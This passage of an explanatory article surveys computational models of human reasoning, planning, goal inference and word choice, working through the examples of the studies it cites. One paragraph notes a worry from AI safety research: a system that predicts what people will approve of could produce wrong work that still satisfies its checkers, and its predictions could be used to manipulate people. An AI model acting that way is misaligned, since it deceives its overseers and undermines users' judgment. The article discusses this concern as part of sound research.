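# Reverse-Engineering Human Reasoning and Communication: Uses in Cognitive Science and AI, and Dual-Use Risks

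## What does it mean to reverse-engineer human thinking?

Reverse-engineering a device means working out how it does its job, usually well enough to build another. Cognitive scientists apply the term to human thinking. They start with something people can do, such as learning a word from two examples or choosing a chess move, ask what problem a person solves in doing it, and write a program that solves the problem the way people do. The result is a cognitive model, a computable account of the steps or principles by which people turn information into judgments and actions. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described such models as quantitative accounts of cognition in the terms an engineer would use to build a robot.

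The program should also make the mistakes people make. For example, a child asked for 52 − 17 may answer 45. A pocket calculator is useless as a model of that child because it gives the right answer. A program that subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column reproduces the mistake, and it predicts that the same child will answer 26 to 41 − 27. Much of the research uses structured tasks like this one, which have explicit states, moves and goals. Other examples are puzzles, board games and building tasks. In such tasks, a researcher can list every option a person had and check the model against each choice.

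### Programs as theories

The idea that a program can be a psychological theory goes back to the 1950s. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described a problem solver as a set of memories that hold symbols, elementary processes that act on the symbols, and exact rules for combining those processes. Such a program yields definite predictions about which problems a person will solve and roughly how long each will take.

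Newell and colleagues used the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic, as their example. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. More important for psychology, its performance depended on which earlier theorems it had in memory. It proved one later theorem in about ten seconds with all the earlier ones in memory, but failed when they were erased. When the researchers put back a single useful theorem as a hint, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. They thought people would respond to hints and stepping stones in much the same way, but acknowledged that the likeness was only qualitative. They had built the program to prove theorems and had never fitted it to human data.

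Think-aloud protocols allowed a closer comparison. A participant talks while working on a problem, and researchers transcribe the talk and compare it with a printout of the subproblems the program tried. Newell and colleagues treated thinking aloud as behaviour, just like circling an answer on a test. Asking people to theorise about their own minds would be a different and weaker method. Simulating people became the declared purpose of their next program, the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon (1961) presented in *GPS* as "A Program that Simulates Human Thought". It used means–ends analysis, finding a difference between the present state and the goal and then looking for a move that reduced it.

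### Marr's three levels

A program can give the same answers as people without following the same steps, so it helps to specify what a model is supposed to explain. The usual terms for this come from the vision scientist David Marr, who described three levels of analysis in 1982. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) lists them as computational theory, representation and algorithm, and neurobiological implementation.

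Adding up a shop bill can be explained at three levels. The computational level covers what the total has to be and why addition is the right operation for the purpose. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress the "why", which a researcher can answer only by looking beyond the mechanism to the task and its surroundings. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying, or counting on fingers. The implementation level covers the neurons, or the circuits if a till does the adding. The child who answered 45 had the right goal but a faulty procedure, so the explanation of that error belongs at the algorithmic level.

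The levels are not strictly separate. An earlier version of the scheme by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that more recent work on resource rationality (the hypothesis that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention) has extended the search for optimal solutions from the computational level to the algorithmic one. The distinction still helps prevent a common mistake. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), when people's answers agree with logic or probability theory, that behaviour alone does not justify concluding that they apply those rules to symbols in their heads.

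Some people reject the whole method. Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, questioned whether taking a system apart piece by piece can work for anything as complex as a mind, and concluded that cognitive science must stop assuming that it can. This may be right about whole minds, but a model of how people choose in one kind of game is much narrower, and an experiment can show it to be wrong.

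### Rational analysis and Bayes' rule

Around 1990, the psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a working procedure called rational analysis. As Anderson (2025) describes it in *Rational Analysis*, the researcher specifies the goal of a mental system, models the environment to which the system has adapted, and assumes as little as possible about its computational limits. The researcher then derives the best possible behaviour, compares it with experimental results, and revises the analysis if the predictions are off. Applied to memory, the procedure treats forgetting as sensible, because a memory should be easy to retrieve to the extent that the person is likely to need it now.

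Critics called such explanations "just-so" stories, because a theorist can invent whatever environment makes the behaviour look optimal. Anderson and a colleague answered this criticism for memory by treating each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand on the reader's memory and showing that the statistics of those demands resembled what the theory had assumed. Anderson concedes that most rational models lack hard evidence of this kind.

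Many of the problems that minds face are inductive, meaning that the evidence does not settle the answer. For these the optimal solution is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after one has seen data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis is true. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

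Suppose a person wakes in summer to grey clouds and considers two hypotheses, a rainy day and a dry one. Say that 20% of summer days are rainy, that 90% of rainy days begin with grey clouds, and that 15% of dry days do. For a rainy day, prior times likelihood is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a dry day, it is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Dividing 0.18 by the sum of the two, 0.30, gives a 60% probability of rain. This is triple the prior, but still leaves a 40% chance of a dry day.

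*Bayesian Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, 2024) recounts that psychologists who first compared people with this rule found that people revised their beliefs too slowly. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that experimenters could lead people to concentrate on the evidence and neglect the prior, which was a worse problem for the theory. A person who neglected the prior in the clouds example would put the chance of rain at about 86%.

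Interest revived when researchers moved from explicit probability judgments to more basic abilities, such as sorting objects into categories or spotting causes. From about 2000, Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths, Noah Goodman and others applied Bayes' rule to structured hypotheses, including logical rules, causal diagrams and grammars. This let them study how a learner might acquire such structures from very little data. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues described the strategy as top-down in *Probabilistic models of cognition* (2010). It starts with the ideal solution, then moves to algorithms that approximate it, and then to neural mechanisms that could run them.

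The "just-so" objection applies here too, since a modeller who is free to choose the prior can fit many different results. Sometimes researchers can measure the prior instead. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as a film's takings or a cake's baking time, and compared the answers with the real distributions. The reply is convincing only where researchers have measured the prior or tested the assumed one in a further experiment.

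### From beliefs to choices

Bayes' rule yields beliefs, and experiments mostly record choices. To connect the two, modellers commonly use the softmax choice rule, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here exp is the exponential function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, apply the rule to a player who chooses between slot machines. If one machine pays out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and the player has learned this, the values are 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 3, the two exponentials are exp(2.4) ≈ 11.0 and exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8, so the player picks the better machine with probability 11.0 / 12.8, or about 86%. That probability is 50% when β = 0 and more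 than 99% when β = 10.

The parameter β stands in for many causes that the modeler doesn't know. For example, it doesn't distinguish a player who picks the worse machine through carelessness from one who picks it out of curiosity. The rule also assumes that people make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it, which is not true of someone with a fixed habit or a false belief.

### One study, step by step

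Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested such rules in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, using two-player matrix games in which each player picks one of two options and the payoffs depend on both picks. They generated 2,416 games and recorded 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents and learned nothing about the results until the end, so the data show how people play a game the first time they see it.

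The next step is to write rival models. An invented game shows how they can differ:

| | Column player picks C | Column player picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks A | row 30, column 15 | row 10, column 5 |
| Row player picks B | row 20, column 15 | row 25, column 5 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory, each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. The column player earns more from C whatever the row player does, so the row player should expect C and pick A. A "level-1" player reasons less deeply and assumes the opponent chooses at random. On that assumption, A earns 20 on average and B earns 22.5, so this player prefers B. The softmax rule turns this preference into a probability. With β = 0.2 per point, a level-1 player picks B about 62% of the time. The main behavioural model in the study combined limited depth of reasoning, softmax noise and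 risk aversion. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict choices from the eight payoffs, without any built-in game theory.

The third step is fitting. The researchers used part of the data to adjust each model's parameters until its predictions came as close as possible to the share of people who picked each option in each game. They then compared the models on games they had held back, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data it was fitted to that don't recur in new games. Wilson and Collins add that the competing models must have a real chance of winning the comparison, a condition modellers can easily neglect.

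Zhu and colleagues scored the models on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (as accurate as the neural network, which was not perfect). Nash equilibrium reached 24%, while level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion reached 82%. When the researchers let small neural networks adjust the depth of reasoning and the noise for each game, the score rose to 97%. People seem to choose less reliably in some games than in others, and the researchers traced the difference to features of the payoffs that make a game harder to think through. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over the games that the researchers' index rated as complex and felt less sure of their choices, though the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). The gap between 24% and 82% is a stronger result, and it counts heavily against Nash equilibrium as a description of how people play a game for the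 first time.

Rankings like these can change with the amount of data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews contests to predict how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With about 10,000, a neural network beat every existing theory, although a mixture of the classic theories did as well with far less data.

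### A theory, an algorithm and a model of the user

The softmax equation can be used in three different ways. A psychologist might fit it to people's choices between slot machines as part of a theory of how people think, and that theory is right only if it describes people accurately. A programmer might use the equation to make a learning program occasionally try an unpromising option. This is an algorithm inspired by the theory, and the programmer should keep it if the program learns well, even if people behave differently. An engineer might build the equation into a household robot so that the robot can infer what its owner wants from what the owner picks up. The robot then contains a human model, which is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts what people think, want, approve of or do.

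Ho and Griffiths distinguish two uses of cognitive science in machines of this last kind. A forward model predicts a person's actions from their goals and beliefs, and an inverse model infers the goals and beliefs from the actions.

The theory, the algorithm and the human model can each exist without the others, though people often confuse them in later disputes. The Logic Theorist used methods taken from human problem solving but contained no model of any user. The robot could predict its owner very well while planning its own movements in a way no person would. The neural network that set the 100% mark for Zhu and colleagues predicts people accurately, but the researchers themselves call it a black box. Success at one of the three is therefore poor evidence of success at another. Similarly, an objection to machines that predict their supervisors doesn't automatically apply to a theory of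 memory, although a published theory can become a component of such a machine.

Many researchers want both to explain the mind and to build AI that works well with people. The 2011 review *How to grow a mind*, by Tenenbaum, Charles Kemp, Griffiths and Goodman, paired reverse-engineering human learning with building more humanlike learning machines. The Computational Minds and Machines Lab at the University of Washington wants to reverse-engineer social intelligence to build AI that can cooperate with people. Some AI safety researchers worry about where this second aim leads, because an AI that can predict what people will believe and approve of might produce work that satisfies the people checking it even when the work is wrong. Whoever controls the AI could also use those predictions to manipulate people, which means influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment rather than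 giving them reasons.

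## How do researchers model people solving puzzles, games and planning problems?

Most puzzles and games are too large for anyone to work through completely, so people do only a small part of the calculation that a perfect solution would take. Researchers have three main ways of modelling how they do it. In models of limited search, a person looks a few moves ahead and then stops. In models of simplified representation, a person plans over a version of the problem that leaves out most of its details. In program induction, a person learns short procedures from examples and reuses them.

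### The cost of thinking

Much of this work starts from resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, presented as a general method for explaining cognition. The formula in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) comes to this:

net value of a strategy = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats choosing what to think about as a decision problem. Each step of thought is an action that takes effort, and the person can stop at any point and act on their current beliefs. The best strategy is the one with the highest value, after subtracting the effort of thinking, among those that a person's brain can carry out.

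Take an invented game in which each move of look-ahead costs a player the equivalent of 0.03 in winning chances:

| Moves of look-ahead | Chance of winning | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Looking two moves ahead is best, even though looking three moves ahead would win more often, because the third move adds only 0.02 to the chance of winning and carries a penalty of 0.03.

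Ho and Griffiths explain why engineers might want such a theory. The classical assumption that people maximise expected utility can be used to predict behaviour in any new situation, but the predictions are often wrong. Psychologists' lists of biases are more accurate in situations they have studied, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. Researchers using resource rationality try to get both accuracy and generality by deriving the biases from the time and effort that thinking takes.

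### Looking a few moves ahead

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues built a detailed model of limited search. They used a game in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

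The model begins with an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is:

value = sum of weight × (own patterns − opponent's patterns) + random noise

The patterns are two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row. A separate term rewards pieces near the centre. A pattern's weight depends on whether its owner moves next, because a player with three in a row can win immediately on their own turn, but the opponent can block if they move first.

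The model then searches a tree of possible moves. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, which the function scores at 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the better one and finds three replies for White, which leave positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would pick the reply worth 0.3, so Black's first candidate is now worth 0.3, and the model explores the other candidate next. This method, called best-first search, always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. The model also prunes any move that scores too far below the best alternative. After each round of search, it stops with a fixed probability.

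In the model, blunders come from lapses of attention. Before each move, the model randomly ignores some of the patterns on the board. If it ignores an opponent's three in a row, it may fail to block it. It can also prune its own winning move.

The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters separately to each player. In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit, and the model predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, far better than random guessing among the empty squares. The researchers also tested 22 alternative models that either lacked one component or replaced it, for example by searching every branch to the same depth. Pattern-based evaluation, tree search and some mechanism for oversights all proved essential.

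Because many models can mimic choices, the researchers also checked the model's search process. They tracked the eyes of ten players and found that the squares the model searched correlated at 0.54 with the squares the players looked at. The size of the model's search tree correlated more weakly with thinking time, at 0.35 on average. When 40 people chose between two moves in positions picked to be difficult, the model predicted 58.6% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, 30 observers who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and could tell the model from human players only 55.4% of the time.

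To study expertise, the researchers had 30 people play over five sessions. The players' ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, enough to take roughly 63% of the points in a match against their earlier selves. According to the model, deeper planning contributed 36 points and fewer attention lapses contributed 46, while the pattern weights got slightly worse. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth and attention also improved with practice, as did the weights, which started out worse than in the laboratory.

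This is good evidence that practice deepens planning, but the depth figures are less reliable. The model estimates that most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report. The estimate is this high partly because the model's random stopping rule often keeps the search going after the choice is settled. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth falls, but the effect of practice remains. In an experiment with time limits, thirty players planned deeper with 20 seconds per move than with 5, as the researchers had predicted, but they played no better. In the fitted model, players made more oversights at the longer limit, which could explain this, but the researchers found that explanation only after seeing the data.

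The oversights may also be less random than the model assumes. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, people could try out moves on a practice board before committing to one, so the researchers could observe their search directly. People concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had opened up, and so tended to miss the opponent's wins. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* addresses gaps like this by comparing the four-in-a-row model with a neural network and using the differences to suggest mechanisms to add.

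In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in an old debate over whether experts mostly recognise patterns or mostly look further ahead. Experts may do both. When van Opheusden and colleagues asked people to rebuild positions from memory, those who had played in the learning experiment restored patterns such as three in a row better than newcomers did. The researchers suggest that recognising patterns faster leaves time to search deeper.

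People seem to search much less when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Their model looks one step ahead, scores each move by how far it advances the player's goal or blocks the opponent's, and chooses with a softmax rule. To judge whether a game is fair, it simulates about six games against itself.

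When 238 people estimated the likely outcomes of games they had only read about, this one-step model explained 81% of the variation between games. Half of the participants predicted the other half about equally well (82%). A version of the four-in-a-row model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65%, and random play explained 47%. When 302 people played games for the first time, the one-step model gave their moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deep-search model did, but only about twice the probability that random choice did, so a lot of novice play remains unexplained. The one-step model also did poorly on games in which completing a line loses.

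The laboratory players whom van Opheusden and colleagues placed at four to six moves of look-ahead had at most a few sessions of practice, and the two models differ in more than depth. The results therefore don't show that people go from looking one move ahead to about five as they learn. Search trees also let researchers compare people with machines. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed a tree from each language model's written reasoning as it played four-in-a-row, and found the planning short-sighted.

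### Planning over a simpler maze

Search models usually take for granted that the player has the whole problem in mind. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, dropped that assumption. In their account, people first choose which parts of a task to represent and then plan as if the rest did not exist. The researchers call the reduced version a construal, and they define its value as follows:

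value of a construal = utility of the resulting plan in the real task − number of elements represented

Their task was a maze with blue obstacles, in which each step loses the person one point. A person who leaves an obstacle out of the construal may plan a route straight through it and get stuck, but each obstacle included also loses them one point. An obstacle is therefore worth including if that saves three steps, but not if it saves half a step on average.

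In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. A rise of one standard deviation in the attention predicted by the model was associated with a rise of 0.13 in rated awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since people may not remember their own awareness well, the researchers then ran a stricter test with 78 new participants, who saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. Some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, so the model's predictions differed from those of a simpler account in which people notice what is nearby. The model predicted both participants' accuracy and their confidence.

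Two control groups helped rule out other explanations. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for just as long without planning a route. Another group of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along a route that someone else had planned. The model still explained part of the planners' memory after accounting for what both control groups remembered. The researchers also tested the model alongside ten other predictors, including distance from the route and measures from standard search algorithms. On each of nine measures, removing the construal model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

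These results support the claim that people attend to what their plan requires, but they do not show how people find out what that is. To obtain the predictions, the researchers' program listed every possible subset of obstacles (128 for a maze with seven) and solved the maze for each, which takes far more work than solving the full maze once. Ho and colleagues say that this procedure is not a model of the mental process. In Marr's terms, the account is at the computational level and does not yet specify the algorithm people use.

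### Preparing for other goals

People can also save effort by planning before they need to. Someone walking to a coffee shop may pass near a grocery and work out how to reach it, then use the answer days later. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, turned this idea into an algorithm, multitask preplay. It trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a, g), the future reward from taking action a in place s when the goal is g. During learning, the estimate moves towards this target:

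reward now + γ × the highest Q available in the next place

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Ordinary learning applies this update only to steps the agent has taken. Preplay starts from a remembered journey, simulates a detour to a goal that was within reach, and applies the same update to the imagined steps. When the agent later has to reach that goal, it can look up what to do instead of planning.

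The researchers tested the idea with 100 people in each of several grid-world experiments. In one, people learned a route to one object and later had to fetch another near it. A shortcut had since opened, so the best route was 55 steps long and the familiar one was 61. People still reused part of the old route 62.8% of the time. Algorithms that store only what they have experienced rarely or never reached the new object. Preplay reached it 97.7% of the time, but it reused the old route 99.5% of the time. Depth-first search, which plans on the spot, reused the old route 39% of the time. Carvalho and colleagues count the human result as a match for preplay, but the human reuse rate is closer to that of depth-first search.

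The better evidence for preplay comes from response times. People started faster from places where they could already have worked out the detour than from unfamiliar places equally far from the goal, even when nobody had told them which goal would come up. This is consistent with people having already done some of the planning, though the researchers acknowledge that response times are only indirect evidence.

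Carvalho and colleagues then used a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, in which players see only part of a large world. *Leveraging Modern AI to Catalyze a New Era* (John, 2025) describes this strategy of testing a model in a simple setting and then checking whether its predictions hold in more realistic ones. People again reused old routes about 67% of the time, whether or not they knew the future goal. The researchers had no planning model that could handle the partial view, so they could compare preplay only with weak alternatives. Artificial agents trained with preplay performed better on 10,000 new maps than agents trained with the alternatives, provided that the training had covered many maps. However, the algorithm had a perfect simulator of the game, which people and household robots don't have.

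### Concepts as short programs

In program induction, researchers model a concept or skill that people learn from examples as a short program. They then apply Bayes' rule to the possible programs. Shorter programs get a higher prior, and a program's likelihood depends on how well it reproduces the examples.

On this account, the child from the previous section who thought that 52 − 17 is 45 may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence. Suppose the child has practised only on problems such as 58 − 23, which need no borrowing. Two programs then fit all the examples equally well: one takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and the other subtracts correctly, with borrowing. If the faulty program takes five instructions, the correct one takes nine, and each extra instruction halves the prior, the faulty program is 2^4 = 16 times as probable. That gives it a probability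 of 94% if these are the only two candidates. A single worked example that needs borrowing would rule out the faulty program.

Finding the right program is hard, because a language with ten instructions allows up to a billion sequences of nine instructions. The modeller also chooses the instructions, which determines which programs are short. For example, a language with a built-in instruction for borrowing would make correct subtraction look easy. Evidence that people find concepts with short programs simple is therefore partly evidence about the chosen language.

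In the best-known application, from 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum represented handwritten characters as programs for drawing them. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, cite it as one of several structured probabilistic models that have reproduced how people learn from little data. But they point out that each of these models can handle only the variables its designer put in. For example, a model of tug-of-war that includes only strength and effort can't use the information that a player has pulled a muscle.

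They have a language model write a new probabilistic program for each problem. The model first translates the observations and questions into code. It then adds background knowledge in plain English, such as the fact that stronger athletes tend to row faster, lists which variables depend on which, and writes the full program. When a commentary mentioned that a player had taken an energy drink, one program multiplied that player's pulling strength by 1.3. A general-purpose inference procedure then runs each program many times with random values for the unknowns, discards the runs that contradict the observed results, and estimates the answers from the rest.

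The researchers tested this on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. People judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried or how well they had shot, and who would win next time. In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that explained how everything worked. In the second, 80 people had to supply most of that from their own knowledge. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which other people had added details such as injuries. The researchers compared their approach with the same language model answering directly, the same model reasoning in words first, and, in the first two experiments, programs they had written by hand.

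The synthesised programs matched people's answers about as well as people matched one another. They matched people better than the language model alone did in most comparisons, though not in biathlon, and the difference was largest in the third experiment, where no handwritten program was available. The language model alone tended to give too much weight to surprises, such as a fast runner's single loss.

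The comparison is dated, however, because its language model, Llama 3.1 70B, is far behind the systems of 2026. Wong and colleagues expected stronger reasoning models to do better both at answering directly and at writing the programs. The method also had trouble inventing new concepts. It could not handle "he was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent events in order. The human data were also noisy, so agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is a fairly low standard.

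### Can costs explain anything?

The "just-so" objection to rational analysis also applies to the penalties that researchers assume for thinking. In the invented game, looking one move ahead is best if the penalty is above 0.06 per move, two moves if it is between 0.02 and 0.06, and three if it is below 0.02. A theorist can therefore justify whatever a player does by choosing the penalty to fit. In a 2020 commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". As a result, they argued, the limits that researchers assume in one area of cognition often have nothing in common with those they assume in another.

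The usual reply, as with priors, is that researchers should fix in advance how much effort they assume thinking takes, or measure it separately. Suppose a player's habit of looking two moves ahead implies that looking one move further is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of winning by some minimum between 0.02 and 0.06. In another game, the second and third moves of look-ahead raise that chance by 0.10 and 0.08. Both gains exceed the minimum, so the player should look at least three moves ahead. If the player still stops at two, the explanation is refuted, unless the theorist can show independently that thinking takes more effort in the new game.

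Ho and colleagues come closest to this standard. They set the penalty for thinking at one point per obstacle and registered their predictions before collecting the data, with the softmax parameter already fixed. The time limits in the four-in-a-row study are also a fair test, because the researchers controlled how long players could think, and planning depth changed in the predicted direction. Collins and colleagues have a weaker claim to resource rationality. Their one-step model does need about 500 times fewer board evaluations than the deep-search version. But they estimated the number of imagined games from people's answers, and they never measured how much effort another step of thought would have required.

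Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, defends starting with the ideal solution and adding limits, such as a limit on memory, wherever people depart from it. This is a reasonable way to look for limits, but a limit added to repair one prediction needs support from other data. If a modeller concludes from one set of mazes that people can hold only three obstacles in mind, the modeller can check this by giving the same people a separate memory test.

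## How do researchers model the way people read actions and use words?

People often work out what others want or believe from what they do and say. Someone who sees a neighbour patting their pockets at the front door guesses that the neighbour can't find a key. Psychologists call this ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others theory of mind. To model it, researchers take the models of planning and choice used for people solving puzzles and assume that an observer has a rough version of them. The observer uses it to infer which goals or beliefs would make the observed actions sensible, a process called inverse planning. The best-known model of how people interpret words works the same way, since choosing a word is also an action.

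### Inferring a goal from a path

Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to divide by the sum over all possible goals. The softmax choice rule gives P(actions | goal), the probability that a person with that goal would take the observed steps.

For example, a person might stand in the middle of a corridor with a café at the left end and a library at the right end. Each step is one metre long. With β = 1 per metre, someone who wants the café steps left with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(−1)) = 0.881, and someone who wants the library steps left with probability 0.119. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, one step left raises the probability that the person wants the café to 0.881. For two steps left, the likelihoods are 0.881² = 0.776 for the café and 0.119²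 = 0.014 for the library, which raises the café's probability to 0.982.

The answer depends on what the observer assumes. An observer who was initially 90% sure that the person was going to the library would still slightly favour it after one step, but would put the café's probability at 86% after two. An observer who thinks that this person tends to wander should use a lower β. With β = 0.25 and equal priors, one step to the left raises the café's probability to only 62%.

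In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this kind of calculation with human judgments. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with a wall and three marked goals, and told them the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall had a gap. When the alien walked around the wall despite the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. They did not draw this conclusion when the alien took the same path around a solid wall.

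In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the alien last moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings:

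| Model | Present goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because all the models made similar predictions on most paths. In some of the few cases where they differed, the alien had gone around a wall with a gap, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. The simple rule rated the two goals about equal, but people remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts. These cases are better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations are.

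No single version of the model performed best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suspected that people choose the kind of goal that best explains what they see, but had not tested this. They also fitted the softmax parameter separately for each experiment, and the best model's value ranged from 0.5 to 5. An engineer therefore could not take a single value from these results for how reliable people assume others to be.

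### Adding beliefs

The alien in the maze always knew where everything was, but real people act on incomplete or false beliefs. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended inverse planning to cover such beliefs and called the result Bayesian theory of mind.

In their main example, a student leaves the office to buy lunch from a food truck. A Korean truck is in view, but the student walks past it and around a building to check a second parking space, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

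To reproduce this judgment, the model considers many combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each one, it multiplies four probabilities:

- the prior probability of that combination and of the situation
- the probability of what the student sees, given the student's position and the buildings in the way
- the probability of the student's new belief, given the old belief and what the student has just seen
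- the probability of the student's next step, given the new belief and the desires, according to the softmax rule

Walking around the building and then turning back both make sense if the student liked Mexican food best and believed the Mexican truck might be there. A student who liked Korean food best would have had no reason to walk around the building, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have had no reason to turn back.

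Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The researchers then removed parts of the model. When they assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A version in which walking takes no effort did about as badly. A rule based only on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, matched the full model on beliefs, but its correlation for desires was only 0.62.

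The second experiment was a harder test because the researchers had not developed the model for it. Participants could not see three food carts and had to infer their locations from the way someone searched for them. The full model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even though the rule now had 48 fitted weights.

The figures for desires in the first experiment are weaker evidence for the model than they appear. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and returning. Within a type, the model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings, so the experiment amounts to about seven tests of the model's predictions about desires, not 73. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the movements made no sense for a rational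 person, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret such behaviour.

Other researchers have modeled how people infer each other's habits, emotions, moral values and social groups, and how they assign responsibility. Ho and Griffiths, who list these models, warn that richer descriptions of what a person might want also make the inference slower. An assistant that has to infer its user's goal faces the same trade-off.

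### Choosing words to be understood

People who want an observer to understand them act differently from people who are only pursuing a goal, such as finding lunch. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people crossed a grid where tiles of certain colours lost them points. Some people only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show an observer which colours were bad. A learning algorithm that estimated the value of each colour from the routes was more accurate with the second group's routes. People can also choose their actions to give an observer a false belief.

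Speaking is the most familiar way of acting to be understood. Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. The calculation has three steps.

It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows which objects each word is true of and nothing else. If a word fits several objects, this listener considers them equally likely:

L₀(object | word) = 1 / number of objects the word fits

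The probability is 0 for any object the word doesn't fit. Next comes a speaker who wants this listener to pick the right object and chooses words by the softmax rule:

S(word | object) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(object | word) − cost of the word))

The rationality parameter α plays the same role as β in the earlier examples. The cost can represent a word's length or how hard it is to say. When α = 1 and no word has a cost, the exponential and the logarithm cancel out, so the speaker uses each true word with probability proportional to the chance that the literal listener would pick the right object on hearing it.

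The last step is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

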